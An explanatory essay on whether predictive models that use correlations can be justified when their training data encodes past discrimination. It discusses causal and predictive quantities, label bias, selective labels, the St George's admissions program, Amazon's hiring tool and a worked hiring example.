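# Whether systems that only find correlations can be defended when their training data carries past discrimination

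## What does it mean to find correlations and not causes?

Predictive systems use records of other people to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a defendant will return to court. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use the estimates to help decide who gets credit, a job interview, bail or a visit from a social worker. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a computer derives the prediction rule from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. The rule relies on correlations, meaning that certain facts and outcomes have tended to occur together, but it doesn't contain an explanation of why they do.

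Makers and users of predictive systems often regard correlations as a perfectly good basis for a decision. Their *correlation defence* is that a system which only predicts from correlations need not explain their causes, and that its accuracy justifies its use. The argument is appealing because people often act on regularities they cannot explain, but it is much harder to assess when the system learned from past cases in a society that discriminated.

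### From past cases to a decision

The usual method is supervised learning. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, explain it with the example of a university that wants to know which students will succeed. The university first collects the records of past students. Each record contains *features*, recorded facts about a person that the model uses as input, such as school grades or courses taken, and a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict.

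The university must choose a label for the model to predict. "Success" could mean first-year grades, the respect of fellow students or salary after graduation, and each would produce a different model. Any label the university picks may differ from the outcome it cares about.

A learning algorithm then searches a large set of possible rules for one that predicts the labels from the features with few errors. This rule is the model. When a new student applies, the university enters her features and the model returns a prediction. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) explains that many such systems compute a score, then compare it with a cut-off to assign the person to a class. People choose the features, the possible labels and the kind of rule the algorithm may consider, but nobody designs the rule itself.

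The last step is a decision, which is separate from the prediction. A university could use the same model to give a student with a low score extra tutoring or to deny her admission.

Developers test a model on cases that were not used in training and count how often its predictions match the labels. Scantamburlo and colleagues stress that the result is a guide to future performance only if the test set is large enough and future cases arise in the same way as the test cases did. For example, a spam filter that worked on emails from 1995 may fail on emails from 2017.

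### Brushing teeth and heart disease

Two things correlate when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. Causation requires more than this. On a popular view, described in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026), X causes Y if intervening to change X would also change Y.

Shalizi (2016), in *Graphical Causal Models*, uses the example of toothbrushing. Suppose that people who brush regularly have less heart disease. Brushing might be the reason, because it prevents gum disease. Gum disease causes constant low-level inflammation, which doctors suspect raises the risk of heart disease. But people who care about their health tend to brush more, exercise more and eat less fat. Health-consciousness is then a *confounder*, a common cause of both brushing and healthy hearts, and it would make the two correlated even if brushing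 did nothing for the heart.

In an invented example, half the population is health-conscious. Of these people, 90% brush their teeth regularly and 5% get heart disease. Of the other half, 30% brush regularly and 15% get heart disease. Assume that brushing has no effect on the heart. Three in four regular brushers are health-conscious, so their rate of heart disease is 7.5%. Only one in eight of the remaining people is health-conscious, so their rate is 13.75%. Regular brushing is therefore strongly correlated with less heart disease, but the rate across the whole population would be 10% whether everyone brushed regularly or no one did.

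Statisticians use different notation for the two kinds of quantity. Let X stand for brushing, and let Y be 1 if a person gets heart disease and 0 otherwise.

- E[Y | X = x] is the predictive quantity. It is the average of Y among the people whose X happens to be x, and it answers the question "What should I expect of a person, given that I see x?" In the example it is 7.5% for brushers and 13.75% for the rest.
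- E[Y | do(X = x)] is the causal quantity. It is the average of Y that would result if somebody set X to x for everyone, and it answers the question "What would happen if we made it x?" In the example it is 10% either way.

Shalizi describes the predictive calculation as selecting part of the existing population, along with whatever else is true of those people. The causal calculation concerns a new population, in which the usual causes no longer determine whether people brush their teeth.

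Whether the predictive or the causal quantity matters depends on what one wants to do. An insurer setting premiums wants the predictive one, and would be right to expect fewer claims from people who brush their teeth. A health ministry planning to hand out toothbrushes needs the causal one. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give a medical example in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. An earlier hospital stay may help predict which heart-failure patients will die, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

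Even a very large dataset generally cannot supply the causal quantity. In *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the *do* notation, argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. A complete table of how often symptoms and diseases occur together would not show whether curing the symptom cures the disease. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. If a coin toss determines who brushes, health-consciousness no longer affects who brushes, and a difference in heart disease between the two groups must come from the brushing or from chance.

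Making only predictive claims partly helps the correlation defence, because a developer can test such claims. Hernán and colleagues point out that prediction needs only a large dataset, an algorithm and a measure of performance, and that these are enough to find out how accurate the predictions are in the population studied. Causal estimates from observational data cannot be checked in a comparable way, even when every entry is correct.

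But some questions about discrimination are about *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened to a person had some fact been different. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes Pearl's "ladder of causation", which places counterfactuals on a rung above seeing and doing. For example, I took an aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone away anyway? "Would this applicant have got the job if she had been a man?" is the same type of question. Pearl counts whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination as a causal question. A model that estimates E[Y | X = x], however well, does not answer such questions.

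### Why training keeps whatever predicts

The standard training procedure aims at the predictive quantity and nothing else. It looks for the rule f that makes the average error on the past cases as small as possible. With squared error, a common choice, that means minimising the average of (Y − f(X))². Consider all the people who share the same features x, and suppose the rule gives each of them the same prediction c. The expected error for this group is

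E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)².

The rule cannot change the variance term, and the other term is zero when c equals E[Y | X = x]. So with enough data and a flexible enough set of rules, the best prediction is the average label among people with those features. The formula does not depend on how the features and the label came to be connected. A feature that reduces the error gets weight whether it causes the outcome, results from it, or is a sign of some third factor.

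*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the best predictor relies more on an effect than on a cause. In it, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The link from X₁ to Y contains random noise with variance σ², while the noise between Y and X₂ has variance 1. The rule that best predicts Y from both features gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10, the cause gets about 0.09 and the effect about 0.91. This weighting suits prediction because X₂ is almost a copy of Y, but raising X₂ by hand would not raise Y.

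Arjovsky and colleagues want models that drop some of these correlations. They imagine a program that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels by relying on the background, because most cows stood on grass and most camels in deserts. They propose collecting data from several environments and keeping only the correlations that hold equally in all of them. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the grass is incidental.

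The remedy needs that variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explicitly assumes that the unwanted correlations differ between the training environments while the relevant ones stay the same. Suppose every branch of a bank treated one group of customers equally badly for thirty years. The resulting pattern in the records might hardly vary from branch to branch, and the method would then have no basis for dropping it. A stable correlation is likely to keep predicting, but its stability is weak evidence of where it came from.

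In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) used the word in a causal sense. The most common complaint, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would fail to hold on new data. A developer who reports having removed spurious correlations may well mean only the ones that fail in this way. Correlations produced by discrimination can hold on new data for a very long time, so they may remain in the system.

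Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the same difficulty in moral terms in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. A learning algorithm has no general way to distinguish knowledge, such as the association between smoking and cancer, from stereotypes, such as the idea that girls like pink. The distinction depends on social norms and moral judgements, which are not in the dataset.

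### Protected attributes, proxies and base rates

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or morality restricts as a basis for discrimination. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that discrimination laws specify these characteristics for employment, credit and housing. They add that a history of oppression can make an attribute sensitive even where no law mentions it.

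A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it after developers remove that attribute from the data. Fazelpour and Danks give the example of home zip codes, which correlate with race in the United States. A proxy may also be relevant in its own right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention the age at which a person began to program, which correlates with gender but also helps to show how much experience that person has.

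The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. If 90 of 100 borrowers in one group repay and 80 of 100 in another, the base rates are 90% and 80%. A gap like this can make a proxy useful for prediction. If zip code indicates the group, and nothing else in the file accounts for the gap, zip code will help predict repayment even if moving house would not change anyone's chance of repaying. In practice, developers usually calculate base rates from the labels, so a gap may reflect what people did, how someone recorded it, or both.

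### What "bias" means

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of delivery times that a company always predicts a few hours too early. Mitchell and colleagues extend the idea to data: there is statistical bias where the sample systematically fails to match the world as it currently is, because it leaves some people out or measures them wrongly. (Engineers also use the word for a built-in preference for, say, simple rules over complicated ones, which is harmless and has nothing to do with discrimination.)

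*Baked-in bias* means that the data records discriminatory decisions or their effects. If a firm's managers passed over women for promotion, its promotion records contain those decisions. Loan repayment records may contain the effects, if some borrowers fell behind because employers had turned them away on account of their race. Every entry in the loan records could still be correct. Mitchell and colleagues, who use the term "societal bias", ask the reader to imagine a perfect measure of crime. Such data would be free of bias in the statistical sense but not in the moral sense, because crime rates reflect how a society treats people and what it chooses to call a crime.

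Statistical bias and the effects of discrimination can occur together, as when officials use arrests to measure crime in a city where the police single out one group. The distinction still matters because better measurement can remove a statistical bias without removing the effects of discrimination. Fazelpour and Danks, who define bias as systematic deviation from some standard, observe that many technical fixes reduce a moral bias by deliberately introducing a statistical one. So a vendor who calls a model unbiased and a critic who calls it biased may both be right, each by a different standard.

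Does the correlation defence hold for a model trained on biased data? If the model predicts its labels accurately, does that accuracy justify acting on the predictions? And can anyone judge or repair the model without asking what caused the correlations?

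## Who argues that correlation is enough, and when are they right?

The correlation defence draws on the work of statisticians, economists and technology writers, though few of them have set it out as a single argument. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The task is to predict an outcome. Nobody is trying to explain it.
2. Prediction needs only associations that stay stable.
3. The associations come from the world and not from the people who built the model.
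4. An accurate forecast is a fair basis for a decision.
5. Therefore the builders and users of the model owe nobody an account of the causes.

Statisticians have argued in detail for the claims about prediction, but the claim about fairness is a moral one that no statistical result could establish.

### Prediction as a goal of its own

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of statistics. In the first, statisticians assume that a particular kind of process produced the data, such as a linear equation plus random noise, and estimate the numbers in the equation. In the second, they treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on a test set. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had led them to questionable conclusions.

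Breiman's own views came from thirteen years as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine, because many toxic compounds contain it or a related element. A trained chemist could work this out from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, but the agency had thousands of compounds to check each year and too few chemists. Breiman had the spectra of 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. An earlier attempt to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables had failed, and he could tell because it raised too many false alarms.

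Breiman also had a reason to distrust the explanations that statisticians draw from their models. Suppose a statistician wants the best equation that uses five of 30 features. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each would suggest that different features matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts.

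Critics of predictive systems can misread correlations too, as one of Breiman's examples of a careless explanation shows. A well-known academic statistician collected data on the salaries, sex and academic performance of a university's faculty, with 25 measures of performance, and fitted a linear equation. The weight on sex was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Breiman complained that the analysis had focused on the model and neglected the problem, including whether the data could answer the question.

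But Breiman still thought causes mattered. His advice was to go for accuracy first, "then try to understand why". He also acknowledged that the theory behind his methods assumes that all cases, past and future, come from the same distribution.

David Cox, another leading statistician, pointed out the limits of this assumption in a comment published with Breiman's paper. Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice for something like short-term flood forecasting, where new cases closely resemble the old ones. But new cases often differ, as when someone asks what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed that such questions require some understanding of the underlying process.

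Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley, worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, which had been selling predictions of this kind since the 1960s. One of his credit models outperformed a simpler one on the usual test sample and again on samples taken one, two and three years later, so associations in credit records can last for years. But the company still rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months, because models lose accuracy as conditions change.

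### Why a false model can predict better

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, described how explaining and predicting differ in practice. A researcher who wants to explain an outcome chooses features for their place in a causal theory. A forecaster needs features that are strongly associated with the outcome, measured well, and available when the forecast is due. For example, the barrel a wine ages in may help explain why the wine is good, but it is useless for a forecast made before the grapes are picked.

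Shmueli also shows that a false model sometimes predicts better than the true one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = Var(Y) + bias² + variance of the estimate.

No model can remove the part of prediction error that comes from the variance of Y. Bias comes from using the wrong kind of equation, and the rest of the error comes from estimating that equation from a limited sample. Someone who wants the true equation tries to eliminate the bias, while a forecaster will accept some bias if it reduces the total error.

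*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two features. The estimated weight on x₁ is 1, with hardly any uncertainty, and the estimated weight on x₂ is 4, plus or minus 10. Suppose the true weight on x₂ is 4 and the uncertainty is a standard error. For a person with x₂ = 1, using the noisy estimate adds about 10² = 100 to the expected squared error, while leaving x₂ out adds only 4² = 16, so the forecaster predicts better without x₂ even though it affects the outcome.

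This supports the first two premises well. If the aim is a forecast, requiring a causally correct model can make the forecast worse.

### "Correlation is enough"

Anderson (2008) made the popular, much bolder version of the argument in *The End of Theory*, an essay for the technology magazine *Wired*. He claimed that very large datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. Scientists could stop proposing hypotheses and let algorithms find the patterns, because "Correlation is enough." His example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting the links to them and had no theory of why one page was better than another. He wanted to treat human behaviour the same way, asking "Who knows why people do what they do?"

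The computer scientist Fernando Pereira called this claim "deeply confused" in a 2008 blog post responding to *The End of Theory*. An algorithm free to pick any pattern will memorise its data or find coincidences, so somebody has to restrict the patterns it may consider. Pereira argued that good restrictions come from scientific theories. He did not oppose large datasets, however. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), he and two colleagues urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were extremely elegant theories.

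Pereira's objection seems right, and it weakens the premise that the associations come from the world and not from the builder. Breiman, for example, drew up the 1,500 possible questions for his chlorine detector after studying the traces that chlorine leaves in a spectrum. A bank doesn't invent the correlation between an address and missed payments, but its choice of features, label and kind of rule affects whether its credit model uses that correlation.

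Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger (2013), in *The Rise of Big Data*, are more moderate than Anderson. They agree that knowing causes is desirable, but argue that knowing "what, not why" is often good enough, because causes are hard to find and people are prone to see them where none exist.

Their best example is fire prevention in New York. The city had 200 inspectors to handle 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings. A small team of analysts combined records on all 900,000 buildings from 19 agencies, compared them with five years of fires, and used the results to decide which complaints were urgent. Buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire, although the brickwork itself did not prevent fires. Inspectors ordered people to leave on 13% of their visits before the new system and on 70% with it. The increase suggests that inspectors were going to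 more dangerous buildings, though it doesn't show how many fires were prevented.

Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger also describe a less reliable system. Google took the 50 million most common search terms and found 45 whose frequency closely tracked official flu figures. In December 2012 the system apparently overestimated the number of cases. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger note that searches change constantly and respond to things like media reports, so a correlation between searches and flu may not last.

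### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues explain more carefully when a forecast is enough. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, but a person who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is.

They express the difference with a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

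dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. It depends on the outcome Y, since an umbrella is worth more in heavy rain, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The other term contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the action's effect on the outcome, which requires causal knowledge. This causal term is zero for an umbrella, because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but it is the only term left for a rain dance, which has no direct value.

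Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among patients of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on the records of 65,395 patients to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

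The example relies on some causal knowledge. Doctors already know that a new hip relieves pain, just as everyone knows that umbrellas keep off the rain. The forecast supplies the one missing fact, whether the patient will live long enough to benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues think many other decisions, including bail and lending, have this structure. Lending is a less convincing case than surgery. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, and the higher payments may make her default. The decision then affects the outcome, so the causal term is no longer zero.

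### What insurers have taken correlations to mean

Insurers acted on correlations long before machine learning. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company of America, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*. In ten large cities he found a death rate of 32.61 per 1,000 among Black residents and 20.12 among white residents. He attributed the difference to race rather than living conditions, and expected Black Americans to die out eventually.

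Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, replied in 1897. As Hoffman was born in Germany, Miller, in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, compared the death rates of Black Americans with those of German cities, using figures from the 1880 census:

| City, from highest death rate to lowest | Whose deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | All residents | 33.40 |
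| Baltimore | Black residents | 32.81 |
| Washington | Black residents | 32.60 |
| Breslau | All residents | 31.60 |
| Königsberg | All residents | 31.50 |
| Louisville | Black residents | 30.73 |
| New Orleans | Black residents | 30.42 |
| Strasbourg | All residents | 29.60 |
| Richmond | Black residents | 28.48 |
| Cologne | All residents | 27.00 |

Miller asked what was killing people in Germany if racial traits were killing them in Baltimore. He also used Hoffman's own figures. White residents of New Orleans had died at a rate of 59.60 per 1,000 in the 1850s, before sanitation improved. Half of the Black children who died had never received medical attention. Miller wanted a comparison with white people who lived in the same conditions, and Hoffman had not made one. The table shows that a death rate this high needs no racial explanation, but it cannot replace the comparison Miller wanted,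 because the cities differed in many ways.

Prediction may need only stable associations, but judging whether an association will stay stable often requires some idea of what produces it. Hoffman treated the high death rate as permanent when it depended on conditions that were already changing. Among Black residents of the District of Columbia it fell from 40.78 in 1876 to 29.54 in 1896, and the Black population of the United States went on growing. A supporter of the correlation defence could reply that Hoffman's mistake was to look for a cause, and that he would have been right if he had only reported the death rates. That is true of the rates at the time, but someone with no theory who projected them forward would also have made a wrong forecast.

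American actuaries, who calculate risks and prices for insurers, later adopted a rule close to the correlation defence. The 2005 version of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 (ASOP 12) covers the sorting of customers into groups that pay different prices. It requires actuaries to show that costs vary with a characteristic, but not to establish cause and effect. Insurers can therefore defend using characteristics such as credit scores on the ground that they predict claims, although many members of the public and some regulators have resisted the use of credit scores.

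The later *Exposure Draft of revision of ASOP 12*, which was open for comment until May 2024, would also require actuaries to have a "rational explanation" for the link, but still not causal proof. This might exclude the oddest coincidences, but it is a weak protection against prejudice because an explanation that sounds reasonable to the people in charge may be false, as Hoffman's was. The Actuarial Standards Board appears not to have adopted this revision, though it adopted revisions of two other standards in 2025.

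### Four conditions

These arguments and their failures suggest four conditions under which a forecast from correlations is a sound basis for a decision:

1. The label records what matters.
2. The people in the data stand for the people about whom the model will make predictions.
3. The association survives being acted on.
4. A forecast is all the decision needs.

A model can only be as relevant as its label. Shmueli advises forecasters to pay attention to how well they have measured the variable they predict and to what it means. Medicare's records of who has died are presumably close to the truth. A manager's rating of an employee is a much less certain record of how well she works, and a model that predicts the rating perfectly will reproduce whatever is wrong with it. (Courts and regulators have their own tests of whether a hiring procedure is valid.)

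The condition about the people in the data follows from Breiman's assumption that all cases come from one distribution. New York's analysts had records of every building in the city, so their model suited New York, but there is no reason to expect brickwork permits to predict fires equally well in Phoenix. Likewise, a bank that has lent almost entirely to one group has little evidence about how others would repay.

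Acting on an association can destroy it. If New York's landlords learned that a brickwork permit made an inspection less likely, the owners of dangerous buildings might apply for permits, and the permits would stop indicating safety. Acting on a forecast can also make it come true, as when the borrower defaults because of her higher interest rate. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that this can happen when doctors use predicted outcomes to choose treatments, and that the model's accuracy does not reveal the harm.

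Finally, the decision-maker must already know what the available actions would do. A university can forecast that a student will fail without knowing whether tutoring would help her. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more broadly that introducing a predictive system changes an institution's policy, so its effects should be compared with what officials would have decided without it. That comparison is causal and can't be made with a test set.

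The correlation defence is right to the extent that none of the four conditions requires a full account of why the features predict the label. But its conclusion is too strong, because anyone who uses a model on people should be able to give reasons for thinking the conditions hold, and some of those reasons will be about causes.

Reading the zip codes on envelopes meets all four. In another comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician Bradley Efron wrote that the post office is happy with any method that gets the addresses right. Breiman describes a collection of 223,000 numerals handwritten by more than 2,000 people. One method, trained on 100,000 examples and tested on 50,000, misread only 0.7%, close to the human error rate.

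The label here is the digit the writer meant, which a human reader can nearly always identify. The writers represent the post office's customers as long as the collection covers the ways those customers write. Many Europeans cross their sevens, for example, so a system trained only on American handwriting might misread their letters. Sorting the mail does not change anyone's handwriting. The post office needs to know only what the digits are, not why people write them as they do, because it can route a letter once it has read them.

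Insurance is a harder case. Suppose that Hoffman's employer had used his death rates only to set prices for the coming year, and had charged Black customers more. Death is the outcome a life insurer needs to predict. If the company also had reliable figures for its own customers, its forecast might well have been accurate, and the price of a policy would probably have had little effect on how long people lived. The company could have met all four conditions while charging people more because they lived in bad housing and had no doctor. A forecast can therefore be reliable enough to use under these conditions even if using it is unfair to the people who pay more.

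## How does past discrimination get from the data into the predictions?

An insurer's death records could all be correct and still lead to unfair prices. Discrimination can also make records misleading or determine who appears in them. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on American discrimination law, distinguishes data that carries the prejudice of earlier decision-makers from data that reflects bias and exclusion in society at large. We can divide these further into four routes from past discrimination to a prediction, which differ in what, if anything, is wrong with the label.

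In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the outcome that people care about and Y for the label in the records. A model learns to predict Y, and its users hope that Y is close to Y*.

### Four routes

The simplest way is through a label that is itself a biased human decision. An employer wants to know who would do a job well (Y*), but it has records of whom its managers hired (Y). If the managers favoured men, a model that predicts Y accurately will also predict that favouritism. Training can't separate the favouritism from the managers' other reasons for hiring, because it fits the model to the average label among people with the same features, and that average includes the favouritism.

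A label can also mismeasure the outcome. Police files record arrests instead of crimes, appraisal forms record what a supervisor thought of someone's work, and hospital bills record what a patient's care cost instead of how ill she was. This is *label bias* if the error differs systematically between groups. (Prejudiced hiring decisions are label bias too, if the employer treats them as a measure of merit.)

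Random errors that affect everyone alike are less serious. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that if the label differs from the truth only by independent noise, adding features generally improves predictions of both the label and the truth. With label bias, an extra feature can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the truth.

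Their example is a model that predicts future arrests from past arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. She has probably committed fewer offences than the other person, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, she is also less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest her again, so a model that includes neighbourhood gives her a higher risk score.

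Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a condition under which leaving a feature out will generally improve predictions of the true outcome. The condition holds if, among people who are alike in the other features, the feature is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Developers can calculate the correlation with the label, but they usually have no record of the true outcome, so they have to make assumptions about how the label came about. This is a problem for the correlation defence, because a developer with a biased label may need a theory of causes just to choose the features.

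*Selective labels* are outcomes known only for the people an earlier decision-maker chose. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university, which learns the grades of only the students it admits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses the example of bail. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether he would have returned to court. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and credit.

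Even when every label is correct, data can be misleading if past discrimination affected who was selected. *Classification*, another chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook, gives the example of a hypothetical company that selects applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from another. Suppose that half the applicants in each group would do well. The company screens group A so carefully that 90% of those it hires do well, but it picks from group B at random, so only 50% do. Its accurate personnel records then show a large difference between two equally able groups of applicants. Selection can also distort the records in the other direction. If managers hold a group to a higher standard, the few they hire will look better than the group's applicants as a whole.

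Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If managers never hired anyone from group B without a degree, the records contain no such person to give more weight to.

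Finally, the data may correctly record an inequality that discrimination caused. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that pupils with worse schooling may end up with weaker college applications. If a state spent less on schools for one group, a model that predicts lower first-year grades for its members may be accurate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, mentions the traces that redlining has left in credit data. Redlining was the practice of refusing mortgages in whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Families who couldn't buy homes had less wealth to pass on, so their grandchildren may really miss payments more often.

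A biased or mismeasured label violates the condition that the label must record what matters. Selective labels violate the condition that the people in the data must represent the people the model makes predictions about. An accurate record of injustice may violate none of the four conditions, as in the insurance example. Discrimination can also enter a single dataset by several routes. For example, a firm may have appraisal scores only for the people it hired, the scores may come from prejudiced supervisors, and the employees may have gone to unequal schools.

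### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program that copied biased decisions long before machine learning was common. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote it to do the first sorting of application forms. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the program was meant to reduce the staff's sorting work and eliminate inconsistencies in it. Franglen analysed how staff made their choices, then modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

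The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, regardless of their academic record.

In a blog post, *A Racist Episode*, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, described how he discovered this. In November 1986 he walked past an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, it returned 37. Low scores were better, and Evans explained that the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. The program penalised race much more heavily than sex.

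A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister told Parliament on 29 February 1988 that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St Georges Medical School*, 1988). The school also offered places to three people it had turned down.

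The editorial stressed that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". Makers of any model trained on past decisions could say the same. This seems a fair account of where the bias came from, but it is a poor defence of the program. The school wanted to find good medical students, and a high correlation with the panel's gradings shows only that the program found the applicants the panel liked. A correlation of 90–95% does not rule out new bias either, because the remaining differences could mostly affect one group.

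St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. The editorial called this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing. Collier could expose the bias at St George's by changing two entries on a screen, which nobody could have done with a panel of doctors.

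Franglen adjusted the program's rule by hand, and race was one of its inputs, so the program was not machine learning in today's sense. Modern training adjusts the rule automatically, and the resulting rule can reproduce a panel's preferences even if nobody mentions race or sex.

Amazon's hiring tool is a more recent example. A team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, Reuters, 2018). The team trained the models on CVs from a ten-year period, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". It also marked down candidates from certain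 women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*). According to Dastin, engineers neutralised particular terms but could not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon eventually shut the project down.

Most commentators blame biased hiring decisions in Amazon's training data. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest another possible cause. If the files left out something that mattered for the job and was correlated with gender, a model would use signs of gender as a substitute for it, even with fair labels. Without the data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

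### A hiring model, step by step

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. In the past, a firm's managers hired 80% of the qualified people in A, 40% of the qualified people in B and nobody who was unqualified. Regardless of qualification, 90% of A live in district 1 and 90% of B live in district 2. The firm deletes the group column and trains a model to predict the managers' decisions from qualification and district.

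| Qualified applicants | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450, of whom managers hired 360 | 50, of whom managers hired 40 |
| Group B | 50, of whom managers hired 20 | 450, of whom managers hired 180 |
| Both groups | 500, of whom managers hired 380 | 500, of whom managers hired 220 |
| Hiring rate the model learns | 76% | 44% |

The firm then needs a cut-off to turn these rates into decisions. *Classification* shows that the rule with the fewest errors predicts "yes" whenever the chance of a yes is above 50%. Under this rule, the firm hires every qualified person in district 1 and nobody in district 2, so 90% of the qualified people in A and 10% of those in B get jobs.

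This rule matches 1,660 of the 2,000 past decisions, or 83%: the 1,000 unqualified people the managers turned down, the 380 people they hired in district 1, and the 280 qualified people they rejected in district 2. But it is right about whether a person is qualified in only 1,500 cases, or 75%.

| Who decides | Qualified A hired | Qualified B hired | Matches past decisions | Right about qualification |
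|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers | 80% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| Model without the group column | 90% | 10% | 83% | 75% |
| Model with the group column | 100% | 0% | 85% | 75% |
| "Hire everyone qualified" | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

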